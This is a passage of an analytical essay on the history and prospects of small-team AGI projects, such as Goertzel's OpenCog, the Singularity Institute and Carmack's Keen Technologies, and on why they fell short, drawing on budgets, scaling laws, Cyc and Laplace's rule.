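Nobody ever ran the complete Webmind design, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence about whether it would have worked. It is better evidence about how much work the design required, since a team of 45 spent three years on it, or about 135 person-years, and did not finish.

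### Novamente

Goertzel started again the same year with a project called Novamente, which is Portuguese for "again" and also suggests "new mind". Several of his programmers were Brazilian. The new team was tiny, and its members worked on the project in their spare time from 2001. When Goertzel (2007) described it in a talk, three people had only recently begun to work on it full-time, and about 40% of the system was written.

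Their program controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world built on a free video-game engine. A human teacher controlled a second figure and could talk to the AI through a chat window. The lessons were very simple, such as playing fetch, or remembering that a hidden object still exists, which babies learn in their first year or so. Goertzel wanted an artificial baby that would learn everything else from its own experience. He chose a simulation over a robot mainly because it was cheaper and easier for people in different countries to work on.

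The money came from consulting. Customers including the US National Institutes of Health and the Army's Intelligence and Security Command used pieces of the software for projects in biology and language processing. They needed fairly simple tools for finding patterns and analysing text, and none wanted to pay for the long and difficult job of building a system that could understand itself.

In the same talk Goertzel gave three dates for AGI. He thought copying the methods of the human brain would take until about 2040, because so little was known about how the brain does its higher thinking. A computer-science approach might get there by 2020, a year he admitted choosing partly because it had "a nice ring to it". He said Novamente could do it in five years, by 2012, if it had enough funding and everything went right.

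He had already put a shorter forecast in the title of a 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", though he said it would take ten years only if people really tried. The singularity is the point at which machines improve themselves and everything else faster than people can follow. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he told that year's Singularity Summit only seven years were left, and finished his talk by asking for money and C++ programmers.

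A condition like that makes a forecast hard to score, because the ten years never begin if nobody really tries. But Goertzel was counting down from ten years to seven, so he seems to have thought at the time that they had begun.

### The $25 million toddler

In 2008 Goertzel founded OpenCog, which made much of this work open source so that anyone could contribute. In an online discussion from about this time, he said his design could reasonably lead to human-level AGI in three to ten years. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be more than enough, and that with care and without too much bad luck, $1.5 million a year might produce amazing results within three years. He thought volunteers might even manage it without funding, though that would be particularly hard.

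Unlike most people who make such forecasts, he also said what would change his mind. He would carry on if he learned that his estimate of three to ten years was too short by a factor of five, but if it was too short by a factor of ten, he would seriously consider working on something else, such as brain scanning. Five times his estimate is 15 to 50 years, so by his own standard he could justify continuing well into the 2020s, and perhaps into the 2050s.

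Goertzel published a full budget in 2010, just after finishing a 900-page book about the design. He wanted about ten excellent AI programmers, five people to make the software run well on many machines, five for robotics and five to build a virtual world. He added a system administrator, two testers, a project manager and a "Minister of Information" to keep the documentation in order. With himself, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager, the team came to 33 people.

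Their pay, at $130,000 each including overheads, came to $4.3 million a year. Hardware and a nice office brought the total to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. Basing the project in Silicon Valley would raise the five-year total to $35 million. Moving it to Brazil or China would cut the total to about $13 million, or $10 million with more local staff.

So 86% of the money would go to people, leaving at most $700,000 a year for computers. The large laboratories later divided their spending in nearly the opposite way. Goertzel was betting that he already had the ideas and that the rest was mostly programming, whereas Byrnes expects little programming but thinks the main idea is still missing.

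Goertzel also expected the $25 million to produce something short of human-level AGI, an "AGI toddler" with roughly the abilities of a small child, controlling a robot or a virtual body. It should, for example, respond sensibly to the request "Build me something surprising out of blocks." He thought this would probably take five years, but possibly as few as three or as many as eight. He guessed that getting from the toddler to a Nobel-winning scientist might not take much longer, but he gave no budget for that.

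Nobody gave him the money. OpenCog had enough to pay a handful of full-time people for about two years. It also had some graduate students at Xiamen University in China and whatever Novamente could spare from its consulting.

### Goertzel's account of what went wrong

Goertzel has always given much the same explanation, which is that he never had enough money for long enough. Webmind was well funded briefly, and Novamente and OpenCog never were. He said that, as far as he could recall, all his projections had been about what an adequately funded project could do.

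He complained more specifically that consulting customers were paying for applications, so the programmers mainly built the parts those applications needed, which weren't the best parts to start with for AGI. In 2010 he estimated that they had implemented perhaps 40% of the design, the same figure he had given in 2007. He remarked that 40% of a brain doesn't have 40% of the function. That may well be true, but a partial system was all anyone could look at, and by his reasoning, unimpressive results from it couldn't count against the design.

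Goertzel also had trouble raising money. He had spoken to a decent number of people who could afford the project, and many were interested. But if they asked an AI expert at their local university, the expert would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. Even Ray Kurzweil, who was considered a wild optimist, gave the date as 2029, so people who read his books might decide to wait until 2025 before worrying about it. They weren't going to read 900 pages, which offered no proof anyway. Goertzel concluded that he needed a demonstration striking enough to do for AGI what Sputnik did for space flight, and that he couldn't build it without the money.

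Some people were glad that Goertzel hadn't got it. One reader told him that developing a self-improving system before anyone knew how to make it safe would only bring the end of the world closer. Goertzel replied that humanity needed a benevolent "AGI Nanny" to protect it from its other technologies, and that the good guys should build AGI first.

### After the deadline

The OpenCog project's website used to show a roadmap with a milestone called "Full-On Human Level AGI", dated 2019 to 2021. By the end of 2021, OpenCog had built neither human-level AGI nor a system with a toddler's abilities.

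Goertzel also did other work during his years on OpenCog. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists him as chief scientist of Aidyia, a company that used AI to trade shares, from 2011 to 2015, and of the robot maker Hanson Robotics from 2014 to 2019. He also founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI programs, which raised $36 million in about a minute by selling digital tokens in December 2017. That was more than the 2010 budget, although the buyers were paying for a marketplace rather than a toddler-level AI.

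When the roadmap's date came, Goertzel kept the theory, but he and his colleagues began rewriting the software nearly from scratch because they had decided that the old OpenCog was too slow and too awkward to scale up. The new version, OpenCog Hyperon, is his current AGI project. It has its own programming language and a knowledge store that can be spread over many machines. In early 2024 Goertzel said that human-level AGI might plausibly arrive in three to eight years. That forecast was for the whole field, but it is close to the three to ten years he had given his own design about fifteen years earlier.

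### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky believed that a small project could build a superintelligence, and in 2000, aged twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, to do it. The institute planned to write a "seed AI", a program just good enough at programming to improve its own code. Each improvement would make it better at making the next. On its early website, the institute guessed that the final version would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. As a first step, it started designing a new programming language called Flare.

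The institute finished neither the language nor the AI. Yudkowsky had at first assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good. Within a few years he decided he was wrong, and that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless its builders had worked out how to make it good. The institute gradually moved from building an AI to working out how anyone could build one safely.

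The institute's relations with Goertzel show how confused the change looked to outsiders. It made him its director of research in 2008 and paid for some of the work on OpenCog, while Yudkowsky was arguing that projects like OpenCog were extremely dangerous. In October 2010 Goertzel attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AGI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless somebody had proved it safe beforehand. He thought nobody had shown this to be true, and that theorising about friendly AI without building anything was likely to be a dead end.

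In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It worked mostly on mathematics until 2017, when it began a new research programme that it later described as largely a failure. It now campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. The institute dropped the seed AI before seriously trying to build it, so the case provides hardly any evidence about whether such a program could work. It does show that people who believe a small team could build AGI don't necessarily want to do it.

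### Peter Voss

Peter Voss, an engineer and entrepreneur who helped popularise the term AGI, started Adaptive AI in Los Angeles in 2001. He hired about a dozen people and spent several years building prototypes. Like Goertzel, Voss wanted a system that learned continuously from a small amount of experience, and he also needed income. In 2008 he launched Smart Action, which sold automated telephone agents to call centres.

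Voss later left the telephone business to work on AGI again, and his current company, Aigo, has also sold conversational agents to businesses. In 2023 he argued that AGI hadn't arrived because almost nobody was working on it directly, and that purely statistical methods, including language models, were unlikely to produce it. His companies have lasted longer than Webmind and have sold working products, unlike most of the projects in this section, but they have not produced AGI.

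Shane Legg, who had worked at Webmind and suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. It began as a small company with AGI as its stated aim, and its founders sold it to Google in 2014, partly to get access to more computing power. Any list of small AGI projects is biased toward the less successful ones, because projects that do well tend to grow.

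### Keen Technologies

John Carmack is the best-known programmer to have attempted a small AGI project in recent years. He wrote much of the code for the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, ran a small rocket company, and was chief technology officer of the virtual-reality company Oculus, which Facebook bought for $2 billion. His interest in AGI grew after OpenAI tried to recruit him. He asked Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, what to read, and Sutskever gave him a list of about 40 papers that he said contained 90% of what mattered, all of which Carmack read.

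Carmack at first planned to work as a "Victorian gentleman scientist", paying for everything himself. In August 2022, his company Keen Technologies raised $20 million in a round led by the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman and the entrepreneur Daniel Gross. Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022) reports that he could have funded the company himself, but thought that other people's money would make him more disciplined. His fame apparently helped him raise close to the sum Goertzel had wanted in 2010, without an AGI demonstration or a 900-page book.

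### Code that one person could write

Carmack explained the bet early in 2023, in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*. He thought the program for AGI would be a few tens of thousands of lines long, something "that one person could write". The Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines. Like Byrnes, he cited the small size of the genome, and he estimated that the part for the brain is about 40 megabytes, loosely coded. He also pointed out that the core logic of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, takes only thousands of lines.

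The genome doesn't support such a small number. At about 40 characters a line, 40 megabytes would be a million lines of code, roughly thirty times what Carmack expects. If he dismisses most of the 40 megabytes as waste, the estimate comes from his judgement and not from the DNA. GPT-3 is a better example, since one person could type its core program in a few weeks. But the number of lines doesn't reflect the decades the field took to find out what to type, or the great deal of computing OpenAI then needed to turn the program into a useful model.

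Carmack agreed that the hard part was finding out what to type. He thought about half a dozen insights were missing, and he had a few candidates, some from papers of the 1970s, 80s and 90s whose authors had lacked the computing power to test them properly. He saw "groupthink" at the large laboratories, which kept releasing copies of each other's products within months, so he made himself a random test point in an area few others were searching. He didn't want to spend $100 million on GPUs before he had the insights.

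Carmack's 60% chance of initial success by 2030 was a forecast for the whole world, though people often quote it as a forecast for Keen. He meant that somebody would have a being running on computers that most people recognised as intelligent and conscious, something like a toddler, and not necessarily of any economic use. He had started at 50% a few years earlier, and he gave 95% for 2050. He said of his own $20 million, "It might pan out, it probably won't." He thought it would be incredibly hubristic to be confident of beating OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories.

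He put his own chances at perhaps "a couple percent". He considered that a good bet because AGI would be worth trillions, and his numbers support this: 2% of $1 trillion is $20 billion, a thousand times what his investors put in. This is an argument for funding long shots, but it gives very little support to the priority premise, since one of the most capable people to try thought he would probably fail.

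### The Atari robot

In September 2023 Richard Sutton joined Keen. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he later shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Amii, the Alberta institute that Sutton advises, said in *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) that he and Carmack were aiming for a genuine AI prototype by 2030, with documented "signs of life". That is a goal for Keen itself, and it is firmer than anything Carmack had said in the interview.

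By 2025 Keen had six researchers, including both men. If $20 million has to last ten years, as Carmack intended, that allows about $330,000 a year per researcher, including computers and all other expenses.

In his slides for a talk that year, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, Carmack lists as missteps of the first three years that he worked at too low a level, avoided larger experiments for too long, and spent time on games for the Sega Master System, a 1980s console. He had also planned to have an AI learn from watching endless video, but had decided that this could wait. He hadn't changed his mind about language models, which he says "can know everything without learning anything". He wanted a program that learned from a single stream of its own experience.

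The team chose games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. Programs had been learning these games in simulation for years. Carmack said that they could reach good scores with enough practice, but that many basic questions were still open. For example, a program that learns several games one after another tends to forget the earlier ones. Its experience with old games often doesn't help it learn a new one, and can even make learning harder. A person who had played such games for years wouldn't start a new one like a novice.

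Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises another of Carmack's complaints, that AI research has become too comfortable with turn-based simulations, which, unlike the real world, pause until the program chooses its move. So Keen built a robot that watches an Atari game through a camera and moves a real joystick. At the time of the talk, the learning program ran on a gaming laptop. Reading the score off the screen gave the most trouble. Some of the programs that played best in simulation did badly as soon as Carmack's team added a realistic delay.

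*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished platform, which anyone can build for under $1,000 with a 3D printer and ordinary parts. The joystick moves about 165 milliseconds after something happens on the screen, a delay close to a human's reaction time. The program practised each of six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, for five and a half hours, and the team repeated this at least four times per game. The program improved at all six, in about 145 hours of play with no human intervention.

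In a second experiment, the researchers moved programs that had learned on one robot to another of the same design. All of them got worse. In Pong, the paddle went the right way but narrowly missed the ball. In two of the games, the team let the program keep learning on the new robot, and it improved again. This is decent evidence for one of Keen's main beliefs, that a program has to keep learning after its makers release it, at least when it controls a physical machine. The platform could also be useful to other researchers.

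Keen's program is also a very long way from AGI. A few months after the paper appeared, GPT-6 Astra was solving most of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar puzzles. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Astra had an enormous training run and Keen's program started from nothing on a desktop computer. Keen is trying to find out how to learn efficiently, and early work on that might be this far from AGI even if it were going well. But Carmack said in 2023 that half a dozen insights needed for AGI were still missing, and nothing Keen has published looks like one of them.

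### Sutton leaves

On 13 July 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed, the lead author of the robot paper, announced that they were leaving Keen to start their own company, Oak Lab. Both were among the six researchers Carmack had listed a year earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton praised Carmack and described the new company as taking "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence".

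The disagreement seems to be about how much of existing AI is worth keeping. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes Sutton as saying that Oak Lab, like Keen, believes in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from experience. But he considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. Keen's robot used fairly standard deep learning. It stored its past experience and repeatedly trained on samples of it, whereas Oak Lab says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. Carmack had his own doubts, and asked on one of his slides whether neural networks are even the right thing, but his team was still building with them.

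According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Oak Lab is in Toronto. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that can learn and plan on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. A single H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts, and eight of them don't have enough memory for a trillion parameters at one byte each. If Oak Lab gets anywhere near this goal, the compute premise will be much more plausible. The company is a few months old, and so far this is only a goal.

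As of December 2026, the outcome of Keen's attempt is undecided. The company hasn't produced AGI or claimed to, and its target date is still more than three years away. Carmack planned for a decade of work and was spending slowly when he last discussed the money in detail. The loss of Sutton makes success less likely, though Carmack had only ever put his chances at a couple of percent.

### Promises and outcomes

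The table leaves out Simon's and Minsky's forecasts because they were about the whole field. It also leaves out Safe Superintelligence because the company has billions of dollars, though its staff is about the right size.

| Project | People | Money | Promise | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 10 planned | $13,500 requested | A significant advance on at least one problem in two months | Gave the field its name, but no such advance that summer |
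| Eurisko, late 1970s to 1984 | 1 | An academic's salary and computers | No date for AGI | Won two war-game tournaments, then stalled |
| Webmind, 1997–2001 | 45 to 50 on AI, perhaps 130 in all | Investors' money, until a multimillion-dollar round fell through | A complete "real AI", given funding | Bankrupt with much of the code written |
| Singularity Institute's seed AI, from 2000 | A handful | Donations | Beyond human level by 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Abandoned; the institute turned to safety |
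| Voss's companies, from 2001 | About 12 at first | Private money, later sales | AGI, by way of commercial products | Working phone and chat agents, no AGI |
| Novamente, from 2001 | 3 full-time in early 2007 | Consulting income | AGI in five years, if funded | About 40% of the design, no AGI |
| OpenCog, from 2008 | A handful; 33 wanted | $25 million wanted over five years | A toddler after about five funded years; human level by 2021 on the roadmap | No toddler; Goertzel is rewriting the software as Hyperon |
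| Keen Technologies, from 2022 | 6 researchers in 2025, of whom 2 have left | $20 million | A prototype with "signs of life" by 2030 | Undecided; has built a robot that learns Atari games |
| Oak Lab, from 2026 | 2 founders | – | A trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, no date | Undecided; just started |

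## Why those projects failed, and what their failure proves

Goertzel blames a lack of money, and he may be partly right. But at least five other things could have stopped the small projects from building AGI, and several could easily have affected the same project. Each explanation implies a prediction that we can check, at least roughly, against the field's history.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
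|---|---|
| Too little money | A project that gets the sum it asked for succeeds, or at least speeds up |
| Too little compute | The same methods start working once chips are fast enough |
| Wrong ideas | Rich projects that use the same ideas also fail |
| Too little data | Progress comes when somebody trains on far more text or experience |
| Too little labour | Teams that put in many more person-years get much further |
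| Distraction by paid work | Projects without customers do better than projects with them |

### Goertzel gets his money

Goertzel's case is the best test of whether lack of money explains these failures, because he named the sum he wanted and later raised more. He wanted $25 million in 2010, about $28 million in 2017 dollars, and SingularityNET's token sale raised $36 million in 2017. According to the company's press release, reprinted by FinSMEs (2017), demand was $361 million, ten times what it accepted. In *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, a note on his website, Goertzel said he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions."

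Nine years later there is still no AGI toddler. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), Shapira asked Goertzel about his projects. Goertzel said that SingularityNET had largely worked on decentralised infrastructure, which would let an AGI run on computers around the world with no central owner. He said his team had also spent three years making the new OpenCog, Hyperon, run at scale. He said it "now basically works" and that they were starting to move a couple of decades of prototypes onto it.

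Part of the effort went into a new programming language. Goertzel had decided in the 1990s that AGI researchers should avoid creating one, because they tend to spend the next thirty years of their careers on it. He says in *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) that this time is different because his team already knows what it wants to write.

More money followed the token sale. In July 2024 SingularityNET announced a $53 million investment in AGI. DatacenterDynamics' *Blockchain-based AI startup to invest in data center modules from Ecoblox* reports that half of it was for a modular supercomputer and data centres. SingularityNET had also joined an alliance whose tokens had a market value of $541 million when Shapira interviewed Goertzel. That figure is the price of all the tokens in circulation, not money the alliance could spend on programmers.

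So a lack of money is too simple an explanation. Goertzel could fairly reply that nobody paid for the 2010 plan itself. Token sales in 2017 also usually took payment in cryptocurrency, which lost most of its value the next year, so $36 million may overstate what he had to spend. But he ran the company, and his estimate of what the work needs has grown since. In 2010, he wrote on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, that he believed he had a recipe for a human-level thinking machine that would work on the computers of the day. In 2026, he told Shapira that he needed "a lot more compute" and a lot more people.

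### A thousand graphics cards

We can test whether a small team with the right idea could have succeeded in 2010 by looking at the computation needed to train GPT-3, which is well short of AGI. Training a model of this kind takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 3.15×10^23 FLOP.

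Nvidia's top gaming card in 2010 cost $500 and could do about 1.3×10^12 operations a second, of which a training run might have used 4×10^11. A thousand of them would have cost half a million dollars, which was within one year of Goertzel's proposed hardware budget. Together they would have delivered 4×10^14 usable operations a second, about as many as one H100 delivers today. At that rate, training GPT-3 would have taken about 25 years, until 2035. The thousand cards also had only about half the memory that training it would normally take.

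But the same cards could have trained GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor from 2019, in about two months, since its training took an estimated 2×10^21 FLOP. GPT-2 wasn't AGI either, but it wrote coherent paragraphs, which would have astonished people in 2010. So the projects lacked ideas as well as compute. Nobody had yet invented the transformer, and hardly anyone thought that predicting the next word was a route to general intelligence.

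If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AGI needs about 2×10^22 FLOP to train, the thousand cards could have trained one in nineteen months. In that case the small teams of 2010 had enough compute and were missing the idea. If AGI needs anything like the compute of today's largest models, they would have failed whatever their ideas. We can't tell from the failures which of these is true.

Around 1990, Goertzel wrote programs that were supposed to recognise patterns and organise themselves, but they led to nothing practical. He wondered whether they were too small or the approach was flawed. It can be hard for researchers to tell which is true of their own work, because a good method tried at too small a scale produces much the same results as a bad one.

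### Scaling laws

Scaling laws give a partial way out, because they let researchers judge a method by its trend instead of by its latest result. They concern a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over a large sample. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the compute used in training:

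loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and a thousand times cuts it by 29%. Kaplan's group found similar laws for the number of parameters and the amount of data, as long as the other isn't the bottleneck. The improvements were small for the money, but they were steady over many orders of magnitude, which gave companies a reason to pay for the next model.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that separates model size from data. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens,

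loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of text that no model could predict. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows. For GPT-3 the formula gives a loss of 2.00, about as much uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely tokens. With unlimited compute but only 400 million tokens, or about 3,000 books, a team could make the second term vanish, but the loss would still be 3.29, which is like choosing among 27. The exact number means little, because this stretches the formula beyond the range it was fitted to. But the result still supports the data explanation for projects before the web, when few teams could get even 3,000 books in digital form. The explanation is weaker for OpenCog, because by about 2010 anyone could download billions of web pages.

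There are good reasons not to read too much into scaling laws. They are curves fitted to past experiments, and no accepted theory guarantees that they will continue to hold. Their details can also be wrong. Kaplan's group advised using most of any extra compute to train bigger models. Hoffmann's group then trained a model that beat one four times its size on the same compute, which showed that Kaplan's advice wasted a great deal of it. The loss these laws predict is also only loosely related to what people want from a model. A small drop in loss can come with a large gain on one task and none on another.

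The most important objection for small teams is that each scaling law describes only one family of designs. The laws for transformers show how much compute it takes to improve a transformer, but a better algorithm could need much less. Scaling laws therefore don't rule out a small team building AGI, even though they explain why none could have built GPT-3 in 2010.

### The bitter lesson

In his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had eventually outperformed the alternatives by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method and much more computation. In chess, programs built on human strategy lost to massive search. In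 Go, they lost to search combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written linguistic knowledge.

If Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is right, most of the small projects were wrong to build in their designers' ideas about how thinking works. Goertzel's team designed separate parts for logic, memory and attention, and Lenat wrote rules of thumb by hand. These were reasonable choices on the computers they had.

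The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that AI still depended on human ingenuity. For example, people designed the networks that transformed image recognition to assume that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton's examples also favour his argument. A program can play itself at chess millions of times at almost no expense, but it can't learn to run a company by starting a million of them.

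In 2020 Sara Hooker, then at Google, raised another doubt. An idea may win because it suits the chips that exist, whatever its other merits. She called this the hardware lottery. Unsuitable hardware may have held back Goertzel's projects. Goertzel and colleagues say that Webmind, designed as a crowd of independent agents, ran inefficiently on ordinary computers but would have suited the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with many thousands of processors. Later, two of the developers connected OpenCog to a neural-network library and found that OpenCog was far slower than the networks, especially when the networks ran on GPUs.

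Sutton's essay is about methods, not about who will discover them. He now works at a tiny company that hopes to run its agent on 20 watts. A small team could find the next method that scales, but if the bitter lesson holds, someone will then have to pay for the scaling.

Goertzel's recent experience fits the ideas explanation fairly well. In 2026 his group connected Hyperon's symbolic memory to ordinary language models in an agent called OmegaClaw. He told Shapira that, for the first time in his three-decade AGI research career, "more capability by far popped out" than he thought he had put in. He acknowledged that the system was piggybacking on language models, which came from the companies he had hoped to beat. He still doubts that language models are enough, and he wrote in Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* that scaling them up further probably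 wouldn't produce human-level AGI.

### Large projects that also fell short

If these projects failed because they were small, large ones from the same period should have done much better. The obvious comparison is Japan's Fifth Generation programme, a ten-year effort the trade ministry began in 1982 to build computers that could reason, hold a conversation and translate between languages. The machines were to run programs written in formal logic on many processors at once. The government spent about $400 million, and the country's largest electronics companies lent researchers.

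The programme built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, and languages for programming them, but it didn't produce machines that could converse or reason like people. By 1992 ordinary workstations had improved so much that few customers wanted special hardware. The ministry gave the software away, but there was little demand for it.

Lenat's Cyc tested the labour explanation even more directly. Lenat thought that a machine needed common sense before it could learn much by itself, and that people would have to type it in. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Such facts are too obvious for anyone to publish, so he didn't expect a machine to find them in books.

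In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that about 50 people worked on it for four decades, or 2,000 person-years, and entered tens of millions of rules and facts. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the writer Yuxi Liu's figure of $200 million for the cost. By these figures, Cyc took eight times the money and twelve times the labour that Goertzel requested in 2010.

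Lenat got roughly the labour he had asked for, and his staff wrote at least fifty times as many rules as he had thought necessary. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Cyc found paying customers, but it never began to read and learn on its own, which had been the purpose of writing the rules by hand. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, admires the project but admits that many of those who know about it dismiss it as a failure.

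Hiring more people wouldn't have helped. Lenat and Marcus say that when the company tried larger teams, total output generally fell, because the work lost coherence and reporting chains grew longer. The way Cyc reasoned also created more work. Its designers began with a general program that could in principle draw any conclusion from any facts, but it was far too slow. They added reasoners for particular kinds of problem, 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the staff would show its reasoning to experts, ask how they avoided all those steps, and often write another reasoner. Around 2013, after more than a million queries in a row had reached the general program and timed out, the team switched it off, and Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

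Byrnes's labour premise needs the opposite pattern, in which one general method makes each new job cheaper than the last.

Language models also showed that Lenat was too pessimistic about text. Thirty million rules at ten words each come to 300 million words, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's training data. Models trained on ordinary writing picked up a great deal of common sense that people had rarely stated explicitly. At first they applied it unreliably. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT said Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Later models handle such questions easily.

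Neither project is a perfect control. The Fifth Generation aimed to build a new kind of computer as much as a new kind of mind, and Cyc's 50 people were a small team by the standards of 2026. Both also relied on formal logic, as did a good part of Goertzel's design. Their failure shows that money and staff don't make an unsuitable idea work. It isn't evidence of what a large team using neural networks would have achieved in 1985, which was probably very little given the computers of the time.

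### Paid work

Goertzel's complaint about consulting was reasonable, but projects without customers did no better. The Singularity Institute lived on donations and soon gave up on building an AI. Cyc spent its first ten years in a research consortium funded by member companies, and after that decade it was still far from learning by itself. Keen has a robot that plays Atari, but it has had no product since 2022 despite having investors.

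Customers can also fund the research a company wants to do. OpenAI sells access to the models it is trying to improve, so subscriptions help pay for better ones. Goertzel and Voss were unlucky that their customers wanted something different from what they were trying to build. That distraction probably explains some of their slowness, but not why nobody else succeeded.

### How much do five failures prove?

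It is tempting to say that small teams have tried this many times and always failed, so the next one will fail too. Laplace's rule of succession turns this into a number. Suppose every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that before seeing any attempts we consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

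1/(*n* + 2)

The previous section's table lists five projects that set out to build AGI and have failed: Webmind, the Singularity Institute's seed AI, Voss's companies, Novamente and OpenCog. The count leaves out the Dartmouth workshop and Eurisko, which didn't promise AGI, and Keen and Oak Lab, which are still at work. Voss is still at work too, but his companies count as failures because he has had 25 years. With *n* = 5, the rule gives the next project a 1/7 chance of success, or 14%.

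That is far too generous, because the rule starts by giving the very first attempt a 50% chance. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the next *m* projects succeeds is 1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so six more small projects would have an even chance of producing AGI between them, which is implausible. Carmack gave himself a couple of percent. Somebody who starts at 2%, as if the rule had already counted 48 failures, ends up at 1/55, or 1.8%, after five more. The five failures hardly change the estimate, which depends almost entirely on what you believed before you heard about them.

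The number of failures is also questionable. Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog had the same leader and largely the same design, and OpenCog began with Novamente's code, so a single design flaw could explain all three failures. Counting them as one attempt reduces the total to three failures and raises the estimate to 20%.

Counting unreported projects would lower the chance. Plenty of people must have tried to write a thinking machine at home and told nobody when it didn't work. Adding a hundred of them would bring the chance down to 1/107, just under 1%. The count also leaves out DeepMind, which began as a small AGI project, because it grew. Including it could raise the chance. Defensible counts can therefore give anything from 20% to less than 1%, even with the same starting assumption.

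Laplace's rule also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is false here. A team in 2001 had no transformer or strong open models to build on, and could afford only a tiny fraction of today's compute.

### Small or early

Most of the failed projects were both small and early, so we can't tell from their failure which was the problem. Webmind would have failed if small teams can't build AGI, but also if no group of any size could have built it in 2001. Its failure was nearly certain under either hypothesis, so it shouldn't make us favour one over the other.

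The Fifth Generation and Cyc were large projects, but they were also early and fell short, which is limited evidence that being early was enough to make a project fail. Large organisations began to do much better after about 2020. Whether or not GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, it is clearly far more capable than anything from 1992. The large organisations of the 1980s weren't short of money or staff by the standards of their time. The biggest changes since then have been in compute, data and ideas.

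Small teams have better prospects today than these past failures suggest, because some of the obstacles have since disappeared for everyone. Large laboratories have benefited more, though, because their compute has grown far faster than a small team's budget.

Today's small projects are therefore the informative cases. One is Keen, which has a deadline of 2030. If it fails with modern chips, published research and a founder of Carmack's ability, that will be stronger evidence about small teams than everything that happened before 2012. But it would still be only one failure, and Carmack expected to fail.

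## What small teams have contributed to AI

No small team has built AGI, but small groups found several of the ideas that today's largest AI systems depend on. These discoveries are the best evidence for the idea premise. Most of these groups used cheap hardware, and large organisations then spent thousands of times as much to turn the ideas into leading systems.

### AlexNet, the Transformer and GPT-1

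In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, two graduate students and a professor at the University of Toronto, won an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs with a neural network called AlexNet. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. It used roughly 5×10^17 FLOP, which would cost about a dollar on rented H100s today. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining the network. The computation two such cards could do in a year of nonstop use would now cost about $60.

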